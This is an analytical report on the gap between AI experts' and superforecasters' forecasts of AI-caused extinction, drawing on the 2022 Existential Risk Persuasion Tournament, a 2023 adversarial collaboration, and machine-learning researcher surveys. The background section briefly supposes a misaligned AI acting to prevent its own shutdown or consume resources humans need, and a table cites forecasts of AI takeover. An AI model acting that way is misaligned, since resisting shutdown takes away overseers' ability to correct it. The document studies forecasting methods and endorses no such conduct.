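# Recruitment, Effort and Expertise as Explanations for the Gap Between Forecasts of AI Extinction Risk

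## The forecast gap and the explanations offered for it

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people predict uncertain events, asked specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median answer was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The question was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants debated for months and could win prizes for arguing well, but few changed their minds. A smaller and more intensive study in 2023 had much the same result. People have since disputed whether the gap reflects who took part, how hard they worked, what they knew, or something that has little to do with AI.

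People who give higher numbers fear, roughly, that developers may build systems far more capable than humans before anyone has solved *alignment*, the problem of making such systems pursue the goals that people intend. A misaligned system might act to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources that humans need to live. In a summary co-written with the institute, Hadshar recounts that participants who gave low numbers replied that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to pursue them, and that humans would fight back. Every number below is a judgment, because there are no past cases to count.

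### Superforecasters and domain experts

The institute, in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, defines superforecasters as seasoned forecasters with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director gave examples of such questions: who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, and whether protests would break out somewhere. This record covers far shorter horizons than a forecast for 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, cite a comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters in which the average question stayed open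 for 214 days, and they add that most evidence on this kind of forecasting covers horizons of up to two years.

The institute recruited domain experts, by contrast, for their knowledge of a particular risk. It looked in academic laboratories, industry and think tanks for people who had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Only some of the experts were AI experts, and the 3% is the median answer of the 29 AI experts who answered the question about AI extinction.

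### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Summaries disagree about how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar's summary lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The two figures were almost certainly swapped, making the correct split 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

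Participants went through four stages. Each person first forecast alone. Superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to engage with each other directly. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. At every stage the institute asked participants to explain their forecasts in writing, and it collected more than five million words of explanations. All participants answered the questions about existential risk, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as AI progress.

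To reward accuracy, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by stating what they actually believe. Such bonuses do not work for forecasts about 2100, since few people care about a small payment they would have to wait 78 years for. For those forecasts, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants gave their own forecast, also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions came. The method has some experimental support. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a trial with 1,500 members of the public on short-run questions, in which people paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

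Hadshar lists the incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary expert surveys, but they applied only to participants' predictions about other people. The institute mainly reports participants' own beliefs, which Karger calls unincentivised. The 3% and the 0.38% are therefore careful opinions, with written reasons behind them, that participants were not paid to get right.

The institute asked about two outcomes. An AI *catastrophe* meant that AI caused the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI *extinction* meant that AI caused human extinction or cut the population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts:

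| Outcome | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

(The figures 6% and 1%, which Karger once gives for AI by a slip in the interview, are the medians for extinction from any cause.)

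The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', or 2.6 percentage points higher. For catastrophe, the ratio falls to between five and six, while the difference grows to nearly ten points. The measure also affects whether AI stands out from other risks. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but by ratio they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war, where specialists gave a 0.5% chance of extinction and superforecasters 0.07%. On extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, both groups gave about 0.004%. Karger infers that experts do not simply inflate every small probability, since the two groups agree where history provides a base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past).

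The absolute values also warrant caution. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the general public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. This came up in the comments on the institute's post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that tournament participants were less affected, because most experts already held views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but it was a guess, and the commenter who had raised the point replied that an effect of that size could shrink a great deal and still matter.

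Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, wrote that the organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that both groups would converge on good forecasts. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in the peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion.

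### The 2023 collaboration

The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out what would change their minds. The study covered only AI and had two groups of eleven. The skeptic group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and written good explanations of their forecasts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

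For eight weeks the two groups read, forecast and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other group, and the two were to summarise each other's positions. Together the participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of AI risk, preferably ones that would have an answer by 2030.

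The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years starting before 2100. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

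Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence, which is fair for the medians. But the means of both groups fell, from 28.4% to 23.8% in the concerned group and from 0.54% to 0.46% among the skeptics, so the gap between them narrowed only because the concerned group's mean fell by more percentage points. Most of the gap remained on either measure, and not all participants credited the debate for the changes in forecasts.

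### Why the two gaps cannot be compared directly

The gap was eightfold in 2022 and 250-fold at the start of 2023 because the two studies chose their groups differently, not because disagreement grew. For the 2022 tournament, the institute defined groups by credentials, either a forecasting record or knowledge of a field, and then asked for their views. In 2023 it selected people for their views, or the views it expected them to hold. Selecting people from the two ends of a distribution guarantees a large gap, and its size reflects the cut-offs as much as anything about forecasters or experts. The skeptical and concerned groups of 2023 also don't correspond to the tournament's forecasters and experts. Two of the skeptics were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records of accuracy on short-run questions.

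The 2022 tournament and the 2023 study also asked different questions. "Existential catastrophe" in the 2023 study is mostly broader than "extinction" in the tournament, because it includes a permanent collapse with several hundred thousand survivors. But a fall to 4,000 people followed by a recovery would have counted as extinction in the tournament and not as an existential catastrophe in 2023. Existential catastrophe is also far narrower than the tournament's "catastrophe", which includes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity even if the rest recover within a generation. These differences in wording do not explain the gap between the 2023 groups, however. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned median was 32% and the skeptic median was 1%.

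The two studies can be compared by how far people in each shifted after being exposed to the other side. In both, they shifted little.

### Four explanations

The gap may be a *selection effect*, caused by who joined the tournament and present before it began. People who already find AI alarming may be more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and those willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction may be unusual even among their colleagues. One commenter on the institute's announcement argued that entering was a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who does this sort of thing anyway, so the experts who accepted would be people drawn to unorthodox ideas. A skew in the opposite direction among the superforecasters could widen the gap. If selection is responsible, recruiting experts by another route, or recruiting equally busy academics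 from unrelated fields, should produce a different gap.

Alexander's complaint was mainly about effort. He thought many participants had not seriously encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was probably too little for even a smart person to absorb them. If so, people who put in more time should end up closer to the other side, and a study devoted entirely to AI should leave less disagreement than one that covers many risks. Karger replies that anyone can make this objection to any study, and asks whether 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 did not. He is right that the objection is too easy to make, because no result can count against it unless the critic says how much effort should be enough. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so a failure to converge after 80 is weaker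 evidence about what would happen than Karger's question suggests.

The third explanation is expertise. Critics often confuse it with effort, but a person can spend a long time on a question and learn little. Expertise here includes both *technical AI knowledge*, an understanding of how machine learning systems are built and behave, and *safety literacy*, familiarity with the arguments and concepts of AI safety. Complaints about the tournament concerned both. Alexander suspected that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms, with no background in the debate about extinction. Peter McCluskey, a participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The two problems have different remedies. If either explains the gap, forecasts should vary with knowledge within each group, so the superforecasters who know most about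 AI should give forecasts closer to the experts' than other superforecasters do. Teaching should also narrow the gap. This is the stronger test, because a correlation between knowledge and worry might only mean that worried people read more about AI.

The last explanation is that the camps differ in *worldview*, the general beliefs they held before considering AI about how the world changes and which kinds of evidence to trust. Karger's favourite example is the Cold War. Someone who thinks the world came close to nuclear disaster may see civilisation as fragile and so expect the worst from AI, while someone who thinks the danger was never that great may expect people to muddle through again. A gap caused by worldview would persist despite new recruits, more hours and better teaching, but so would a gap with a cause nobody has thought of yet. Testing the explanation therefore requires its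 further prediction that forecasts of AI risk correlate with beliefs that are not about AI. Participants in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for other risks. This seems to reflect a general view that the world is fragile, but Karger points out that someone who expects AI to make biological or nuclear disasters more likely would show the same pattern.

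More than one of these explanations could be true. Worldview and selection in particular could work together, if people who see the world as fragile go into studying catastrophes and people who see it as stable go into forecasting elections. Recruiting differently would then change the gap between the groups, but worldview would still correlate with forecasts among the individuals in any sample.

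Rosenberg and colleagues classify the explanations differently, and their scheme is the one most often cited. Their first hypothesis, that the groups had engaged too little, contained weak participants or misunderstood each other, covers effort, expertise and part of selection. The second is that the groups expect different things of AI by 2030, the third that they expect different things in the longer run, and the fourth that they have different worldviews. The second and third describe what the groups disagree about without explaining why. If the groups disagree about how soon AI will far surpass humans, for example, the reason could still be who joined, what they had read, or how they think the world works.

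### Three separate questions

Much of the argument over these studies confuses why the gap exists with why it persists after debate. The initial gap depends on where people's estimates came from before they met, and selection is a natural candidate for explaining that. But selection does not by itself explain why the gap persists, since people with unusual starting points can still learn from each other, and one might expect them to when they hear good reasons.

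Karger and colleagues propose a different explanation for why the gap persisted. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were people with limited reasoning ability who looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing result fell. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. Commenting under the announcement, one participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, and another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such a complicated subject. All of these explanations could be true regardless of why the two groups started with different forecasts.

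Neither selective recruitment nor a lack of expertise would settle which side is right. If only alarmed experts signed up, the median of 3% misrepresents experts in general, but the true probability could still be 3%, or 30%. If superforecasters know little about machine learning, their 0.38% deserves less weight, but it may not be too low. The tournament also offers weak evidence that better judges worry less. In both groups, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts on this task only because they were better at predicting superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Events so far have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation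 between accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved and beliefs about long-term risk.

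## How the AI experts came to be in the sample

The AI experts behind the 3% median had chosen to work on AI or its dangers, and in 2022 they agreed to spend months debating human extinction. Worry about AI could have made either choice more likely. If it did, the 29 experts who answered the question about AI extinction were more alarmed than the experts who did not take part, and perhaps also more alarmed than people who looked into the subject and then chose other work.

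The argument from self-selection holds that worry influenced both choices. Even if it did, the median overstates *informed* opinion only if the worry did not come from knowledge of AI. If people become worried by studying AI, their worry reflects what they have learned.

The AI experts in the sample had both entered the field and volunteered for the tournament, and either step could have been selective. Selective volunteering is an ordinary sampling problem that the organisers could reduce by recruiting differently, but selective entry into the field would remain even if they surveyed everyone who studies AI risk. Karger allows for some bias of this kind. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, he says that the superforecasters may know too little about the topic, or that the experts may be biased towards thinking the risks higher than they are.

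### How much selection it would take

An invented example shows how strongly volunteering can affect a median. Suppose there are 1,000 AI experts, of whom 300 put the chance of extinction at 15% and 700 put it at 1%. The median is 1%. If 16% of the worried experts sign up for a tournament but only 4% of the others do, the sample contains 48 worried experts and 28 others. The worried experts now make up 63% of the sample, so its median is 15%, even though no expert has changed their forecast.

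The mean is less sensitive. It rises from 5.2% among all the experts to 9.8% in the sample, not quite doubling, while the median rises fifteenfold. The median also jumps all at once, when the worried experts become a majority of the sample. In this example, that happens once they are more than 2.3 times as likely to join as the others. If they were only twice as likely, they would make up 46% of the sample and the median would still be 1%. The same arithmetic applies if the selection happens in two steps, since people who are twice as likely to enter the field and then twice as likely to volunteer are four times as likely to be in the sample.

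Apart from two very low outliers, the 29 AI experts' actual answers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale between about one in a thousand and near certainty, rather than split into two camps like this. Selection would therefore have shifted their median gradually. The spread also allows a rough estimate of how strong selection would have to be to explain the whole gap. If the spread were perfectly even, about a quarter of the AI experts in the tournament would have answered below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. For the median of all AI experts to be 0.38%, half of them would have to give answers below it. Experts above 0.38% would then have to be about three times as likely as experts below it to have ended up in the tournament.

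This rough estimate is based on only 29 answers and should be given little weight, but it suggests that the argument needs a strong but not absurd effect. A threefold difference would be surprising in a five-minute poll, but less so in a project that asked for months of work on extinction risk.

### Where the institute looked for experts

The organisers advertised for experts and approached organisations working on existential risk, relevant academic departments and research laboratories, according to a summary of the tournament's biological questions that Williams co-wrote with the institute. They did not draw experts at random from a list. One advertisement appeared on the main online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which extinction from AI is a prominent concern. The organisers wanted people who had studied existential risk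 "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The advertisement included an endorsement from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement.

The money might attract people who were not especially worried, but the subject, the venue and the endorsement would mostly attract people who already thought existential risk was worth studying.

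The organisers then selected from the applicants. Two analysts independently categorised them by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements after a group discussion. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of the study's two published versions, quotes the journal version as reporting more than 500 expressions of interest, from which the institute offered places to the best qualified. If that is right, most of the people who came forward did not take part. Screening for credentials does not necessarily favour people worried about AI, but it cannot make up for the absence of those who never applied.

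The tournament's experts had a wide range of backgrounds, so they could be well informed without being a cross-section of a profession. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the tournament report's description of well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and generalists who studied existential risk at think tanks. Among the 14 biorisk experts, Williams counts eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor, with some people holding more than one role.

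A reader asked whether the biorisk experts might be unusually worried. The institute replied that it expected them to be more concerned than, say, people attending a large conference on global health security, because several of its recruitment channels were close to effective altruism or directly focused on existential risk. It then edited its text to warn that the group was unlikely to be representative, and added that it was unclear what population a representative sample should come from. The same suspicion reasonably applies to the AI experts, because the advertising covered all the risks.

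#### The 42% figure

Critics usually support the suspicion with one statistic. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The statistic is genuine, but people often read too much into it. It covers all the experts, including those on nuclear war, climate and biology, and the share among AI experts could be higher or lower. Meetup attendance is also a crude measure, since it includes people who went once out of curiosity and misses those who have read the movement's writing on AI for years but never gone to a meetup.

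The figure also doesn't show that people with these ties gave higher forecasts. Showing that would require comparing the AI experts who had attended a meetup with those who had not, which the commenters who cite the 42% don't do. The figure can, however, be used to estimate the largest effect the ties could have had. If the 42% also holds for the AI experts, about 12 of the 29 had these ties. If all 12 gave forecasts above the median, removing them would make the median the ninth-lowest of the original answers instead of the fifteenth-lowest. On the same assumption of an evenly spread distribution, the median would fall from about 3% to about 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' figure. If the 12 instead held much the same range of views as everyone else, removing them would barely change the median.

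In the worst case, the ties are common enough among experts to account for most of the gap, though assuming the worst case would be unjustified. They are too rare among superforecasters to matter much. Dropping the 9% with such ties, even if all of them gave high forecasts, would move the median by only about four places in a ranking of 88.

Removing effective altruists from the sample to reduce bias would also remove some of the people who know the arguments about AI extinction best, because they have spent more time on those arguments than most people have. Whether this would make the sample better or worse depends on the reasons for their beliefs.

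#### Those who left

About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, against 19% of the superforecasters, leaving roughly 39 of the 80 experts and 72 of the 89 superforecasters. The commenter who thought that joining would appeal mainly to experts drawn to unorthodox ideas took the difference as a sign that many experts had second thoughts. The same commenter guessed that people worried about AI might also be more anxious by temperament, and suggested checking this by giving all participants a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of academics who work on unrelated topics.

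Both are good proposals, but the dropout rate is weak evidence for the theory behind them. One participant replied that he had kept going because he had made a commitment, believed in forecasting and wanted the money. Another mentioned how much effort it took. Busy experts who lacked those motives, or found the effort too great, could have left whatever they thought of AI. Dropout would raise the median only if less worried experts left at a higher rate than more worried ones, and a high overall dropout rate does not show that they did.

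### Surveys with a defined population

A better test is to invite everyone on a list compiled without regard to how worried they are about AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has done this several times with researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, including in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the 2016 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round.

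| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5% |

Most of these people had gone into AI to build it. If worry about AI affected who entered the field, it probably kept some of the most worried people out. Their medians were still slightly higher than the 3% of the tournament's AI experts and more than ten times the superforecasters' 0.38%. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the tournament's unusual recruitment produced its experts' high estimate, since experts recruited in a very different way gave similar estimates.

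The surveys and the tournament asked different questions, though. For the question about long-run effects, respondents had to assume that machines had become able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which a skeptic may doubt will happen this century. The question in the last column needs no such assumption, but it counts "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" along with extinction, which would include a world in which humans survive without any control over their future. Neither question had a deadline of 2100, although a separate group in the 2023 survey answered a version limited to the next hundred years, and their median was again 5%. All these differences would tend to make the survey figures higher than answers to the tournament's question.

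Wording also affects the answers in ways that logic doesn't explain. In both 2022 and 2023, the researchers asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. If a change of wording can double an answer that should have stayed the same or fallen, the difference between 3% and 5% means very little, and the two figures agree only roughly.

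The surveys also have a volunteering problem, because about five out of six people did not reply. As in the invented example, researchers who worry about AI may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about its future. The survey teams compared respondents in the 2016 round with a sample of non-respondents on characteristics such as seniority and citations, and in the 2023 round they limited what people could learn about the content before deciding to take part. The 2016 comparison is useful, but it can't show whether non-respondents were less worried about extinction than equally senior colleagues who replied.

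The worst case is again uninformative. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If every non-respondent thought the danger negligible, that 38% would be only about 6% of everyone invited, and the median could be close to zero. But selection that extreme is hard to believe in a survey that was mostly about when machines would manage various tasks. The survey also took minutes rather than months, so a mildly curious researcher had much less reason to refuse it than to refuse the tournament.

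A less obvious weakness is that the surveys and the tournament were not independent. As background to the AI question, the tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Experts who were unsure may have stayed near that number, so their 3% may partly reflect earlier surveys and estimates. However, the superforecasters saw the same list, and most of them gave estimates far below 5%.

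Together, the surveys make it unlikely that volunteering for the tournament explains most of the gap, though it could still have raised the expert median somewhat. The surveys provide little evidence about the opinions of AI risk specialists, since most machine learning authors don't specialise in AI risk.

### Worry about other risks

If the institute's channels attracted worried people in general, the specialists in other dangers should also have given higher forecasts than the superforecasters, and they did. The figures for AI and nuclear war are median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the main tournament. The pathogen figures come from a survey at the end, because the organisers feared that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

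| Cause of extinction | Specialists in that risk | Superforecasters | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7 |
| Pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% | 1.0 | 84 |

The gap is widest for AI in percentage points, but as a ratio it is ten times larger for pathogens. However, only seven biorisk experts answered the pathogen question, so one or two different people could have changed the median a lot.

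A cause specific to AI, such as superforecasters' ignorance of machine learning, cannot explain the gaps in the table for nuclear war and pathogens. Recruitment could explain all three gaps, because the same advertisements brought in all the experts. So could an entry effect that operates separately in each field, or experts knowing things about each danger that generalists don't. The table doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

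Williams also found that the biorisk experts and the superforecasters gave fairly similar answers when the tournament asked about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. The experts' estimates were higher mainly for mass death overall. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the experts were simply more fearful by temperament, one would expect their estimates for the particular routes to be higher too.

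### When good arguments do the selecting

The usual reply to the self-selection argument is that people may enter a field because its arguments are good. Most oncologists believe that smoking causes cancer, and nobody discounts their opinion because they chose to work on cancer. If the case for AI risk is strong, people who understand it will tend to be convinced, and some of those convinced will change careers. The field would then be full of worried people, just as it would if it had attracted people who were already anxious.

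Philosophy of religion is a useful test case because the same dispute arises there and survey data are available. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked professional philosophers about the main questions of their discipline. About 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in philosophy of religion.

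These specialists know the arguments for and against God better than their colleagues do. Someone who always defers to specialists should therefore take the 72% as strong evidence that God exists, but few atheist philosophers do. They point out that religious people are much more likely to choose the subject. De Cruz (2018) surveyed academic philosophers of religion for *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* and concluded that factors such as upbringing and education influence their views. The theist can answer that the arguments persuaded some of the specialists, and that many atheists have never studied them properly. Percentages like the 72% are consistent with both explanations.

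It would help to know what people believed before they specialised and how their views changed as they learned more. Agreement among philosophers of religion that God exists adds little evidence if most of them already believed at eighteen, but a good deal if many began as atheists and were persuaded by the arguments.

AI experts' worry about extinction is more likely to be a response to an argument than a theist's belief is. Hardly anyone is raised to fear misaligned machines, and the field is so young that many of its members must have met the arguments as adults. This favours the experts, but it does not show that they are right. Suppose that 100 people read the case for AI risk, ten find it convincing, and those ten go to work on the problem. Every expert in the resulting field was persuaded by argument, but a survey of the field would leave out the 90 people who considered the same argument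 and rejected it.

To measure this, researchers would need to follow everyone who studies the arguments, including those who go on to do something else. Better still, they could assign the arguments to people who had not chosen to study them. The 2023 collaboration did something similar when the institute asked its skeptic group to read the case for concern, and the group's median hardly moved. That is some evidence that exposure alone does not produce alarm, but it is limited because the institute had picked the skeptics for their low estimates, so the sample was selected in the opposite direction.

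### The concerned group of 2023

The institute deliberately recruited worried people for the other half of that study. Rosenberg and colleagues began with recommendations from staff of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funded the study and had long supported work on AI safety. They then searched more widely, for example at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

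The group's initial median of 25% is therefore not evidence of what AI experts in general believe. Its members' first forecasts ranged from 4% to 65%, so at least one person the institute had expected to forecast above 10% gave a lower figure.

The referrals could have affected the debate itself. People who know each other's work, or who are admired by the same funder's staff, may share assumptions and rely on the same few arguments. The skeptics would then have heard from only one school of thought among people concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy's staff also recommended some of the skeptics' background reading, and one of the outside specialists who answered their questions worked there, so a single network shaped much of the case the skeptics heard. The recommendations may have favoured confident advocates, who explain a view well but may be slow to give it up. If so, a less committed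 group might have changed its forecasts more, though six of the eleven lowered theirs during the study and none raised them.

The funder's role cannot explain the disagreement the study examined. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters had already appeared in a 2022 tournament, for which the organisers recruited people by other means. All eleven skeptics also put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in that tournament, months before the institute asked anyone at Open Philanthropy to suggest people for them to debate.

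## How the superforecasters and the skeptics were chosen

Selection could also have lowered the superforecasters' and skeptics' estimates. People become superforecasters by predicting the near future accurately, which may favour those who expect the world to change little. In 2023, the institute chose its skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, partly because their estimates of AI risk were low.

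### What earns the label

The label "superforecaster" goes back to a contest to forecast world events that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project did far better than its rivals. According to Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*, a second-hand summary of a page by the company Good Judgment, the superforecasters were the project's top 2%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that research supports the claim that superforecasters stay accurate on short-run questions. Some of the top 2% in any contest are there by luck, but their scores should drop the next time, so luck is unlikely to be the main reason for the superforecasters' record.

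A forecast for 2100 is a different kind of task, most obviously because the horizon is 78 years instead of months. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting over 25 years beat simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some types of question, though they were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less. This is mildly encouraging, but the result is for experts, not superforecasters, and 25 years is less than a third of the way from 2022 to 2100.

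Forecasters of short-run events can also learn quickly from their errors, which forecasters of extinction cannot do. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that someone can estimate very small probabilities. Karger says that most evidence about forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. Under the Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, forecasters lose the square of the difference between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of an event is 0.38%, a person who answers 3% will lose, on average, only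 0.0007 points more than a person who answers 0.38%. Someone who answers 70% when the true chance is 50% loses an extra 0.04 on average, nearly 60 times as much. So a forecaster could reach the top 2% on ordinary questions while being eight times too high or too low about rare events, with almost no effect on their score. Even a test designed for rare events would be slow, since there is about a 5% chance that none of 100 independent events happens if each has a 3% chance.

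The superforecasters' record is still relevant, though one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI results argued that it counts for less with AI, because geopolitical events have clear reference classes, which supply base rates, and AI has few. Another replied that extinction by AI is partly a geopolitical question, because an AI would have to win a struggle against humanity, and superforecasters know more about such struggles than AI experts do. Both points seem right, but they apply to different parts of the forecast. A superforecaster's experience should help more in judging how governments would respond to a dangerous system than in judging whether anyone will build one. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and experts were on par overall in accuracy on the 38 short-run tournament questions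 that had resolved by mid-2025.

Selecting forecasters for short-run accuracy might by itself produce low estimates of AI risk. In any given six months, most governments stay in power and most feared wars don't start, so a forecaster who tends to expect little change will often score well. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics of 2023 tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. If the contest rewarded that assumption, superforecasters would carry it over to questions about 2100, for which it has been tested far less. This is speculation. Good forecasters also have to notice when things do change, and the skeptics may have had other reasons for their view. But if it is right, selection and worldview are compatible explanations, because the contest would have selected for a worldview.

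### Who took part in 2022

Karger contacted many superforecasters personally and advertised on the forum where they discuss what to work on next. Three told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. He concludes that the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

Three more very low answers would move the median of 88 answers by only one or two places. But most people who turn down an invitation don't explain why, so there could have been many more like these three. If so, the median for all superforecasters would be below 0.38%, and their true gap with the experts would be wider than the institute measured, unless the experts' own self-selection cancelled this out.

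Some participants doubted that everyone in the superforecaster group deserved the title. One, quoted by readers discussing the institute's AI results, wrote that as far as they understood, the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, "but I'm really not". Another participant saw several baffling answers and got the impression that the selection had not been very strict. A commenter replied that they were unsure how far one person's experience could be generalised.

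That caution is reasonable. The first participant was unsure of their own classification. The later teams mixed superforecasters with experts, so the second participant may not have known who wrote each baffling answer. Some mislabelling also would not explain why the median was so low. When the institute asked members of the public for percentages, their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, about five times the superforecasters', so ordinary volunteers included by mistake would more likely have raised the group's median than lowered it. Even if ten of the 88 were mislabelled and all ten gave high answers, removing them would shift the median by only five places in the ranking.

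### Samotsvety: accurate forecasters with other ties

At least one group of accurate forecasters who were recruited differently from the tournament's superforecasters gives different answers. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Samotsvety (2022) published its members' forecasts of AI risk. The group's founders had competed as a team on the forecasting site INFER. They later invited people with very strong records, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open. A few members are also superforecasters.

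| Forecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 11 members | Takeover by misaligned AI | 25% |
| Samotsvety, the five who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Takeover by misaligned AI | 14% |
| Tournament superforecasters (88) | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% |
| Tournament superforecasters (88) | AI causes extinction | 0.38% |

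An AI could take control and leave most people alive, so a takeover could reasonably be more likely than extinction or mass death. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before AI became capable of attempting a takeover, which raises the estimate a little.

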